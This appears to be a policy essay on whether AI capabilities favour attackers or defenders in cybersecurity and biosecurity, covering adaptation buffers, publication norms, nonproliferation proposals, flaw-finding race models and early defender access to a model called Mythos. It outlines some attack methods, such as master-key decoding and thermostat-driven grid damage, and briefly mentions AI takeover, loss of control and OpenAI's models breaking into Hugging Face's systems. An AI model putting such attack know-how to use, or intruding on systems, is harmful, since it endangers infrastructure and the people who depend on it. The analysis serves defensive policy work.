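Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a fixed capability gets cheaper to reach and why the leading developers can stay ahead anyway. In their model, money buys computation at a rate that depends on the hardware, and computation produces performance at a rate that depends on the training algorithms. They call the resulting relationship between investment and performance compute efficiency. As chips and algorithms improve, the same money buys more performance every year. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

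Every improvement that makes AI models cheaper to train has an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a more capable model. Suppose that training becomes ten times cheaper in a year. A company that could never have spent $100 million can now train last year's $100 million model for $10 million. But a developer that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $1 billion the year before. By the time a hobbyist can afford a model with some dangerous ability, the largest developers will probably have developed abilities that nobody else has.

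The lead may be wider than this simple model implies, because the largest developers have raised their spending faster than everyone else and increasingly keep their best algorithms secret. It can also vanish quickly if a developer publishes an AI system's parameters or a thief steals them, because other people can then use the system without paying to train it. The simple model leaves this out by assuming that people can use only what they have trained themselves. The lead can also disappear on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits. Software has done this with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost nothing left to gain and everyone else can catch up.

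Being ahead protects other people only if a better model can prevent or undo what a worse one does, as it often can in computer security. A developer with the best model can look for flaws in widely used software, and programmers can fix them before a weaker model finds them. Once installed, the patches keep working after attackers catch up. Pilz and colleagues add that even when attackers have a model of similar quality, a large company can run more copies or run them faster.

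In biology, a lead may help much less. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model of proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. A cure would also have to go through months of trials, as the Bundibugyo vaccines have. The large developers also may not be the first to reach a dangerous capability. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed roughly a thousandth of the computation used for OpenAI's GPT-3 language model from the same year. A small laboratory might therefore develop a dangerous biological tool before there is any warning from frontier models. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of abilities that heavily favor attackers, which is closer to nonproliferation than Toner wants to go.

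### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a capability spreads. It begins when people can clearly foresee the capability, or when a frontier model first shows it, and it ends when the capability is widely available. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They can use the frontier models to prepare, and Toner hopes they will, but most of her suggestions do not depend on good AI beating bad AI.

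In cybersecurity, she would start a very large program to teach operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they are likely to face and help them change their practices. She would also give companies incentives to build each new frontier ability into widely used security software before attackers get it. She wants plans for restoring the economy after a major attack. Her biosecurity list includes screening orders for DNA and other sensitive materials, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and building factories that can scale up a vaccine quickly. She also favors threat-agnostic medicine, such as a universal flu vaccine or antivirals that work against many viruses.

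Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these measures only as a sketch. Most of them continue what governments have already tried, but the limited time before a capability spreads changes which ones are worth starting. A health ministry can buy masks within a year, while a universal flu vaccine may take far longer, as the mRNA platform did. If that buffer lasts a year or two, the useful defenses are mostly those that already exist and need money or a legal requirement. Slower research has to begin before anyone knows which capability it will defend against.

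To lengthen the buffer, Toner supports "limited, targeted" efforts to delay a capability's spread. Frontier developers already keep most of their new models private, and comparable open-weight models appear months or years later. She considers this delay valuable and would like to keep it. She also proposes better forecasts, so that preparation can start sooner. She praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with the work of making a biological weapon. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

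Quantum-resistant encryption is the best precedent for gaining time through a forecast. Cryptographers knew what a large quantum computer could break and started on replacements early, so nobody had to restrict quantum computers. Forecasts about AI are rarely that definite, and people may ignore good ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, says in *The AI Security Landscape* that the latest models' cyber abilities continued a visible trend and should not have come as a surprise. If they surprised policymakers anyway, the visible trend did not give anyone more time to prepare.

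Toner suspects many supporters of nonproliferation would be content with a longer buffer. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose proposal she was answering, do mean to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. But when she presses other advocates, she often finds they want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. Many of them are at least as worried about AI taking over as about misuse, and she thinks they talk about hackers and bioterrorists because that sounds more respectable. She believes this makes them less credible, because the public hears a call for permanent surveillance.

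### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for deciding how to use the time before a capability spreads. It divides the path from a model to a disaster into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Training a model to refuse certain requests acts on the first step, and releasing it in stages acts on the second. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and acts on the last three steps, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the wider effects.

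In one example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear phishing emails, each tailored to a particular employee of a weapons company. The initial harm occurs when an employee falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's files. The wider effect comes later, when the criminal sells the stolen weapon designs to a foreign government, which copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses.

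To avoid the attack, the company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the authorities could make punishment likely enough to deter some criminals. To defend against it, the company could train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and limit the most sensitive files to a few people, who would need a colleague's approval to open them. Remedies take effect after the theft. If the company had placed false documents among the real ones, the buyer could not tell which designs to trust. A government could also try to make the foreign buyer a less attractive employer for the company's engineers, because documents are often of limited use without people who have the practical knowledge.

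Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to phishing is mostly defense in this narrower sense. Its mail filters and staff training have to improve as the messages do. But a rule that two people must approve access to a file works however convincing the email is, and so do the false documents. Backup power in hospitals, which Bernardi and colleagues recommend as a remedy for attacks on infrastructure, also helps however sophisticated the attack is. Such measures are the safest use of a short buffer because the next model will not make them obsolete.

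For every new danger, society would have to assess the risk, choose a response, put it in place and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues point out that two US research agencies, DARPA and its health counterpart ARPA-H, paid for work on hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay by one of the same researchers, compares the process to road safety. Deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drunk driving. The comparison is encouraging except for the time involved, since cars had been on the roads for more than 70 years by then. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI could create problems faster than institutions can deal with them, and that some of the damage might be permanent.

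### OpenAI's "defender's window"

OpenAI now explains much of its cybersecurity policy in similar terms. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) predicted that AI with advanced cyber abilities would almost certainly become available worldwide, and said that democratic countries should use their temporary lead to build a lasting defense before then. The company proposed tiers of access to such models, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful ones, and opposed both unrestricted release and limiting access to a few selected organizations. Small hospitals and water utilities, which often cannot run such models themselves, would get help through security firms and other intermediaries.

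That summer OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender's Window* that defenders' lead was short. OpenAI had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but other companies had since published open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier. When he tried a publicly available model on his own simple website, it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. He also gave a reason to think that defenders could gain a permanent advantage. OpenAI is training models to write more secure code than any person could, and models that are good at mathematics could prove that a program lacks certain flaws. If that works, defenders could use a lead of a few months to produce software that stays safe after the lead is gone.

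In September, OpenAI prepared a broad release of its Astra model but kept the strongest cyber tools for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). This is close to the modest delay Toner has in mind. On October 21, OpenAI published a blueprint for governments, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which defines the defender's window as a brief period in which AI gives defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". OpenAI wants governments to use this period to get advanced AI to defenders, and to require the companies that build, host and use AI to secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to deal with much older problems, such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance.

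The window differs slightly from Toner's buffer. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* lists two structural advantages for defenders: they can let AI agents read their own code, and they can use frontier models while attackers rely on open-weight ones. A chart on the page has one curve for the frontier, one for widely available models and one for defenders. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a version of the same page, describes the chart and defines the window as the area between installed defenses and what widely available models can do. By that definition, a better model at OpenAI doesn't help a hospital until the hospital has used it to fix something.

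On the chart, the defenders' curve climbs until it meets the frontier and then rises with it indefinitely. This is the most optimistic part of the chart, though OpenAI says the curves are illustrations, not measurements or forecasts. The company had more than 250 people work on its own security and still found a gap between the patches its engineers had accepted and the fixes running across its machines. Few hospitals or water utilities could make a comparable effort.

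OpenAI also sells the tools it is urging everyone to adopt, and some of the urgency comes from its own models, which broke into Hugging Face's systems. But others without that commercial interest have reached similar conclusions. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that by most assessments China will have comparable models in slightly less than a year, if it does not have them already. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likens restricted early access to a quarantine that gives defenders a head start, and warns that the head start is worthless if they waste it.

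The same article proposes a cyber version of Operation Warp Speed that would decide which defenders most need help, turn the models into usable tools and distribute them widely. The vaccine program is a good precedent for spending money early and doing several things at once, but it is less helpful on distribution. A vaccine dose is the same in every clinic, while each water utility has its own old equipment, some of which will stop working if an engineer installs the wrong patch.

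### When the buffer is too short

Toner accepts that her strategy could fail. If society has to deal with several new kinds of attack within a few years, along with economic disruption, a geopolitical crisis and perhaps AI systems that nobody can control, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even one threat could be too much if infrastructure operators find it very hard to change their practices. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. That would leave almost no buffer in which to adapt, because people would already have the models on their computers and nobody could recall them. She still thinks her strategy is better than clamping down on access, because she expects long-term restrictions to fail as well and to limit freedom more.

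She also excludes AI takeover from the argument. She is much less confident that adaptation would work there, because people have long experience of adapting to powerful tools used by criminals and terrorists but none of dealing with machines smarter and more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues, however, apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. They suggest requiring human approval for the most important decisions, auditing the others and removing AI systems that make harmful ones. Those remedies depend on people still being able to remove the systems. An adaptation buffer is useful because defenders get the capability before dangerous users do, but if the frontier model itself is the danger, that danger is already present when the buffer begins.

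## The view that AI is harder to defend against than past technologies

Kapoor, Narayanan and Toner all expect defenders to find something that works against misuse if they get enough time and money. Other researchers doubt this, arguing that the reassuring precedents come from fields where a good defense happened to exist and was cheap to distribute, and that many attacks using AI will have no such defense. The argument began as a dispute about whether scientists should publish their work and has since become a case for denying most people access to some AI systems.

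### Lessons borrowed from software flaws

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back its larger versions, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. It then released them gradually and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and the public later.

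Critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 borrowed arguments from computer security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how a University of Washington team published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI's caution by saying such models were not dangerous. When he released his own team's model, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Two master's students at Brown University built their own copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them noted that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

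Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often make sense for software flaws. They object that AI researchers had adopted the conclusion without checking whether the conditions behind it also held for AI.

### Who gains when knowledge spreads

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publishing adds little if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or learning it from each other. Its effect also depends on whether they can apply the knowledge, since some publications contain everything an attack requires and others are useless without a laboratory and years of training. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but could not have made it. Who is in the zone depends on what researchers release. A new insight is most useful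 to experts, code helps less skilled programmers, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train one.

Researchers often defend publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe set this argument aside and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Defenders may also have the knowledge already. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers and may not need a published paper to learn how people could misuse its platform. If defenders lack the knowledge, publishing it helps them only if an effective defense exists and they can afford to distribute it to everyone who needs it. Sandberg sets similar conditions for differential development.

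A newly discovered software flaw is a good candidate for publication. Flaws turn up constantly, and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery, so an attacker may well find the same one independently. The main reason to keep it secret at first is that even an unskilled attacker can use it with ready-made exploit code. But programmers can often write a patch within weeks, which removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

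Suppose instead that biologists publish a way to make a dangerous new virus. Few attackers could have discovered it themselves, and they would still need laboratory skill to use it, so the publication might matter a great deal to a small number of people. Defenders may gain little, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe's example is HIV, for which there was still no vaccine more than 35 years after scientists identified the virus. (Drugs can now prevent most infections in people who take them, so defenders sometimes find another way, but this one also took decades.)

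The third case is a weakness in the master-key systems that many hotels, offices and apartment buildings use, which the computer scientist Matt Blaze published in 2003. In a typical lock of this kind, each pin opens at two heights, one for the tenant's key and one for the master key. Someone with an ordinary key can make copies of it, vary one notch at a time, and see which copies still open the lock. A lock with five pins and seven possible heights allows 16,807 different keys, but finding the master key takes at most 30 tries. The attack takes little skill, and Blaze knew of no simple and complete remedy except giving up master keys, which are useful. Even if every building manager agreed to give them up, they would have to change the locks door by door.

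Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been even worse. Only a government could have used it, but it would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without teaching either country much about protecting its own. By contrast, a programmer who knows how an attack exploits a software flaw knows what to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe note, however, that the spread of nuclear weapons can also deter attacks, because the attacker has to fear retaliation.

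The fields developed different habits of secrecy. The Manhattan Project was more secretive than locksmiths are, and locksmiths are often more secretive than people who look for software flaws. When Blaze, who came from computer security, published his attack, locksmiths called him irresponsible.

### Changing a habit instead of a line of code

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse will often resemble the master-key problem, because AI can take over roles that people expect a human to fill. In 2019, for example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone and trick a company out of money. They exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, using a finished tool that they probably could not have invented themselves.

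The habit of recognizing people by voice is much harder to change than code. A software patch removes a mistake nobody wanted, whereas people who stopped relying on voices would lose something useful every day. No central authority can send out the change either. A company can tell its staff to call back on a known number before paying a large sum, which costs little and works well, but somebody has to persuade every company to adopt the rule and every employee to keep following it under pressure. Most people will not call back each time a relative telephones. Warning the public can also backfire, because people who learn to distrust fake messages may begin to distrust true ones.

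Software that detects AI-generated speech or text may not avoid this problem, because attackers can train their systems to get past it. In tests with Grover, articles that had already passed the model's own detector were harder to catch, unless the detector then trained on many of them. A detector for telephone fraud would also have to listen to people's calls, and it would produce false alarms. If one call in a million were fake and the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of the genuine ones, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real fraud.

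These arguments were openly tentative and date from a time when GPT-2 was an advanced model. OpenAI released the full version in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so GPT-2 gave little support to the worry about mass-produced text. The doubts about detection have held up better. In January 2023 OpenAI released a tool for recognizing AI-written text, but withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate. In the company's own test, it caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. Impersonation has also become more ambitious. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with convincing fakes of colleagues. The broader claim, that openness helps attackers more in AI than in computer security, is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened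 if researchers had kept the same models private.

In 2020 the obvious misuses of AI were fake text and fake voices, but current models can also find software flaws and write exploits. Part of the danger is therefore now in computer security, the field where the lessons borrowed for AI were soundest. Patching is relevant again, but the comparison is still imperfect. Publishing one flaw lets the developer fix it, but anyone can use a published model to search for thousands of flaws at once, including in programs that nobody maintains.

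### Where attackers may keep the advantage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI is often "offense dominant" in biology and critical infrastructure, meaning that it helps attackers more than defenders. They do not extend this claim to all software. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

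In biology, the argument is mainly that developing a cure for an engineered pathogen takes a long time, and the pathogen copies itself in the meantime. People who hold this view fear that AI will guide small groups through making such a pathogen. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Sarin is a chemical and cannot spread from person to person. The cult had also tried and failed to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, so the case is evidence that such groups exist, but also that practical skill was a real barrier.

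*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes a study by the research organization RAND, which also found that biology currently favors the attacker. Defenders' one clear advantage was their greater resources, which cheaper biotechnology may reduce. The summary suggests approving vaccines and treatments faster to narrow the gap. Testing the Bundibugyo vaccines also took longer than manufacturing them.

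Hendrycks and colleagues point to infrastructure's "patch lag", the time between the release of a fix and its installation, which can last years or even decades. Some systems have to run without interruption, and others depend on old programs, sometimes from companies that no longer exist. In the meantime, an attacker could switch thousands of digital thermostats on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be much more resilient.

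They add that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) similarly argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that exploiting a weakness usually takes less planning and cooperation than protecting everything, so even a technology that is neutral in itself may be easier to use for attack. But they also say that the same AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another.

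The argument that an attacker needs to find only one flaw is weaker for serious attacks, because finding a way in is only the start. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who regularly says that attack is easier than defense on the internet, writes in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations* that the balance in government operations is more even than people believe, and that such attacks do not come out of nowhere. When a state has to prepare an operation, the defender has more than one chance to notice it. If AI makes the preparation quick and cheap, defenders may lose some of those chances.

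Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US program of the 1980s to intercept nuclear missiles in flight, as a historical warning. Despite heavy spending, it never produced an impenetrable shield, and offense stayed dominant. The program shows that money cannot always buy a defense, but it had to meet an unusually high standard. If the Soviet Union had launched 5,000 warheads and the shield had stopped 95 percent of them, 250 would still have landed. A hospital that stopped 95 percent of serious network break-ins would be doing well. In *The Economics of Cyberwar*, Bellovin likewise argues that defense against nuclear war does not look feasible, but that cyber defense can succeed against all but the strongest attackers.

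Pandemic defense does not have to be perfect either. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin imagines someone releasing a "super plague" that kills 45 percent of the people it infects and is about as contagious as measles, with each person infecting 18 others. To make the outbreak shrink, defenders would have to prevent more than 17 of every 18 infections, or about 94 percent. Hardly any single measure could do that, but the effects of several measures multiply. If cleaner indoor air prevented 80 percent of infections, and masks and isolation prevented 75 percent of the rest, each case would cause an average of 0.9 new ones.

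Those percentages are only illustrative, and very few buildings have air that clean. Buterin complains that governments are neglecting such basic measures, although they need no coercion and, he guesses, at most $5 billion of public money. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a defense may well exist, but it is hard to get into millions of buildings. This problem is less hopeless than having no defense, but an attacker still benefits from it.

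### Whether one weak field is enough

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue against relying on defensive acceleration at all, because some fields may be offense-dominant. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They consider a future in which governments regulate AI lightly and dangerous capabilities eventually reach terrorists. The threat of retaliation does little to deter someone who is willing to die, so defensive technology would have to work "in all relevant domains" to block every weapon of mass destruction that AI makes available. They consider this a very strong requirement.

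If ten fields each have an independent 95 percent chance of staying defensible, the chance that all ten do is only about 60 percent. With 20 fields, it falls to about 36 percent. The computer scientist Wei Dai made a related argument, which Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put to Buterin in their interview. If AI speeds up research in every direction, a single line of research that favors attackers could cause a catastrophe, even if all the others favor defenders.

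Buterin replied that defense-dominant fields can compensate for an offense-dominant one. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but he thought it unclear whether physical warfare as a whole now favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. A reader who commented on the interview found this hard to follow, writing that good cyber defense does not seem to make up for weak defenses against pathogens, and that physical warfare is hugely offense-dominant if it includes nuclear weapons.

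The reader is right about an attacker who can avoid the well-defended field. Someone who grows a pathogen with ordinary equipment in a private laboratory doesn't have to get past a firewall. As computers become harder to attack, some attackers may switch to biology. Compensation works better when the attack has to pass through the better-defended field. If a terrorist has to steal a pathogen's design from a research institute, or tamper with a DNA company's screening software, better cybersecurity also helps defend against biological attacks. Buterin gave an example of this kind when he said that fixing cybersecurity would rule out the disaster scenarios in which a superintelligent AI hacks its way to power.

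The disagreement is partly about how to combine the offense-defense balances of different fields. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as an open question. Suppose attacking costs 50 times as much as defending in one field, and one fiftieth as much in another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root, is exactly 1, which suggests that offense and defense are balanced on average. But if the second field is engineered pandemics, attackers could still cause a catastrophe. For catastrophes, the field where defense is weakest is a better guide than the mean, as Barnett and Scher assume.

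The essay also explains how a defense in one field can make another more dangerous. In its example, a country builds impenetrable walls to keep out a neighbor's army. A second neighbor has a secret stock of biological weapons but has never used them, because the disease would spread back across the border. Once the walls are up, it no longer has that reason to hold back. A more realistic case would be a state that vaccinates only its own population against a pathogen and then has less reason not to release it. Sharing vaccines and air filters widely, as Buterin proposes, would reduce this danger and protect more people.

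Barnett and Scher's argument still depends on which fields count as relevant. It is strong only where one successful attack could do catastrophic and lasting damage. Engineered pandemics clearly qualify, but most criminal uses of AI do not. Cloned voices, for example, may favor criminals for years, but a society can survive a lot of fraud. Even for pandemics, a weak defense shows only that defensive acceleration is not enough by itself. A country that has secured its power grid but not prepared for an engineered virus is still safer than one that has done neither. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks, and they suggest combining it with strong controls on the supply chains for dangerous technologies. They would want the ability to halt AI in any case, because their main concern is loss of control.

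In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin was also open to restrictions, accepting that some sectors might have to slow down. He said technology might eventually settle at a level where defense is reasonably easy, but that the transition could be rough because sudden jumps break protections people had relied on.

### Whether offense dominance justifies restriction

Hendrycks and colleagues draw a simple rule from the offense-defense balance. People should spread defense-dominant technologies widely and should not spread technologies that are both catastrophic and offense-dominant. It follows, they think, that governments must restrict access to AI systems that can engineer weapons of mass destruction. They propose three kinds of control:

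- **Chips.** Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, licensing every sale and sending inspectors to check that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. Chips could also report their location and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad.
- **Model parameters.** Developers would guard these against hackers, spies and their own employees, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards and nobody could recall the copies.
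- **Safeguards.** Companies would detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA suppliers can refuse an order for a known pathogen.

The proposal relies on precedents as much as the case for openness did, but its precedents come from arms control. One is the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical weapons material after the Soviet Union collapsed. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the United States and China could cooperate similarly on chips, because neither wants terrorists to have dangerous AI.

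Comparing chips with uranium raises the same problem that Shevlane and Dafoe found in comparing AI with software flaws, because people can copy a finished model without the chips that trained it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that controlling chips will limit what rogue actors can do, because computing power closely tracks performance on standard tests. In Toner's terms, this argument suits a frontier target better than a fixed capability. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the features built into chips to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers obtain, but not to be perfectly secure.

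If a capability favors attackers over defenders, that is a reason to want it to stay rare, but Toner objects that nobody can keep a fixed level of capability rare for long. Buterin counts nuclear nonproliferation as a success so far, but he also thinks that slowing technology down cannot work forever, because whoever finds a plausibly deniable way to cheat will get ahead.

A temporary restriction can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that once a capability spreads, it brings a 2 percent chance of catastrophe every year. Over 50 years, the total risk is about 64 percent. Keeping the capability rare for the first five years, with no risk during that time, lowers the total only to 60 percent if nothing else changes. But if defenders use those five years to cut the later yearly risk to 1 percent, the total falls to 36 percent. Offense dominance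 therefore does not remove the need for defensive work. The harder a restriction is to maintain, the more its value depends on what defenders build while it lasts. Buterin makes the same point in defending a possible cut in computing power, saying that a year of "wartime mode" could easily achieve as much as a century of complacency.

In biology, controls on materials may also last longer than controls on models. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defense, but they agree with Kapoor and Narayanan that monitoring DNA synthesis is worthwhile, and think it could reduce some biological risks at little cost.

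## Does the same model help defenders more than attackers?

It is much harder to fund only the protective side of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, than to fund a vaccine platform without funding a pathogen. Given a program and a short instruction, Mythos reads the code, proposes places where the program might fail, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit. Anthropic did not train it to do this. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) explains that the skill emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

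To make a model that could protect software but not attack it, a developer would probably have to make it worse at understanding programs, which would also make it worse at repairing them. A general-purpose model's ability to find flaws therefore can't be limited to defense. Developers can mainly choose who gets the skill, when they get it and with what safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, restrict risky cyber uses in their public models and offer less restricted versions to vetted security professionals. Attackers and defenders can make the same request, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that overly aggressive safeguards can hamper defenders.

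Some uses of the model still help defenders without helping attackers. One is translating an old program from C into a memory-safe language, and Bengio and colleagues mention rewriting large codebases as one way AI could harden software. A search for flaws, however, produces a list that either side can use. Whether that helps defenders more than attackers depends on how fast each side searches, how many flaws there are and how much the two sides' lists overlap.

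### A race to find one flaw

In a hypothetical case, a program contains one undiscovered flaw. Defenders find such flaws at a rate D and attackers at a rate A. If both rates stay constant over time, the chance that defenders find the flaw first is D/(D+A).

If each side would need a year on average, both rates are 1 per year and the defenders' chance of finishing first is 1/2. A model that makes both sides ten times faster leaves that chance at 10/20, or 1/2. If only the defenders get the model, their chance rises to 10/11, or about 91 percent.

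Defenders can get much of this benefit from a short period of exclusive use. If they have the model one month before attackers do, their chance of finding the flaw first is about 75 percent. With three months, it is about 88 percent. This supports Toner's view that a temporary delay can be worthwhile, as long as defenders start searching immediately.

Making both sides faster at finding flaws can favor attackers, because defenders also have to repair what they find. Suppose a repair takes a month. At the original speeds, defenders have about a 46 percent chance of finding the flaw and finishing the repair before attackers find it. If both sides search ten times faster but the repair still takes a month, the chance falls to about 22 percent.

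A serious intrusion usually involves several races, since the attacker has to get past one defense after another before anyone notices. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models this and concludes that the chance of at least one breach depends heavily on the relative speed of the two sides. For example, if 100 intruders attack a company and each must win five races in a row against equally fast defenders, each has a 1 in 32 chance, and there is a 96 percent chance that at least one gets through. If the defenders are twice as fast, each intruder's chance falls to 1 in 243, and the chance of any breach to 34 percent.

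Defenders can also slow attackers down. A company can require a person to approve risky actions, limit how quickly data leaves its network, or lock an account after suspicious behavior. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts. Even when the same model helps both sides, these controls strengthen defense without giving attackers a new ability.

### When both sides search harder

The race concerns a single flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead ask how many flaws an attacker will know about that the defender does not, and in their model the answer depends heavily on how hard both sides search. In a program with N flaws, the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random and independently of the other. The attacker can then expect to have A × (N − D)/N flaws that the defender has missed.

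With 100 flaws in the program, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 5 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

A tenfold improvement on both sides leaves the attacker with about five times as many usable flaws if each side goes from finding 5 flaws to 50, but with none if each goes from 10 to 100. When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds, but at high levels of effort the defender has found almost all the flaws.

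This helps explain an old disagreement in computer security. In 2005, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that looking for flaws did little good because attackers were unlikely to rediscover the ones defenders found. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this can be true when both sides find only a small fraction of the flaws, but expect it to stop being true as both sides find more.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that highly optimized tools may find more of the same flaws than people searching in their own ways, and that this would help the defender. In the extreme case, both sides run the same AI model in the same way and find the same 50 flaws, so the attacker knows of none that the defender has missed, instead of 25. If defenders run their AI model first and fix the flaws it finds, they might therefore be safer against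 attackers who use the same model than against attackers who use a different but equally good one.

Two other assumptions are less realistic. The first is that no new flaws appear, whereas programmers add code every day. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the long run would decisively favor defense only if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. The second is that the defender makes the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that the favorable result depends on companies investing in defense. If D is zero, as with old software that nobody maintains, the attacker can use every flaw it finds, and a better AI model only helps it find more.

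It is hard to tell how close defenders are to finding most of the flaws in their software. According to Bengio and colleagues, one AI system in a DARPA competition found 77 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software. But planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that have survived years of review. Google and Microsoft both received Mythos. From June to September 2026, Google had 671 published vulnerabilities a month, up from 70 before the launch, and Microsoft had 592, up from about 100. Discoveries were still growing quickly, which suggests that many flaws remained.

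### What early access did for defenders

Those companies belonged to Project Glasswing, which gave the faster search to defenders alone by granting selected organizations early access to Mythos for defensive work. Anthropic chose the 12 launch partners, which included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and IBM joined in May. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, studied the effects using public records of about 177,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026.

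Mosk's main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo. Anthropic's terms barred them from Mythos throughout, and many make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. The AI they did have was weaker. On a US government test of writing exploits, Mythos scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Mosk's second comparison group is 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle and Intel. Some may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the program on June 2, so this comparison ends in May.

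The Glasswing firms increased their disclosures by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more vulnerabilities per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. The model also helped with flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. Disclosures of these increased about as much as disclosures of memory errors, which are easy to confirm because they make a program crash.

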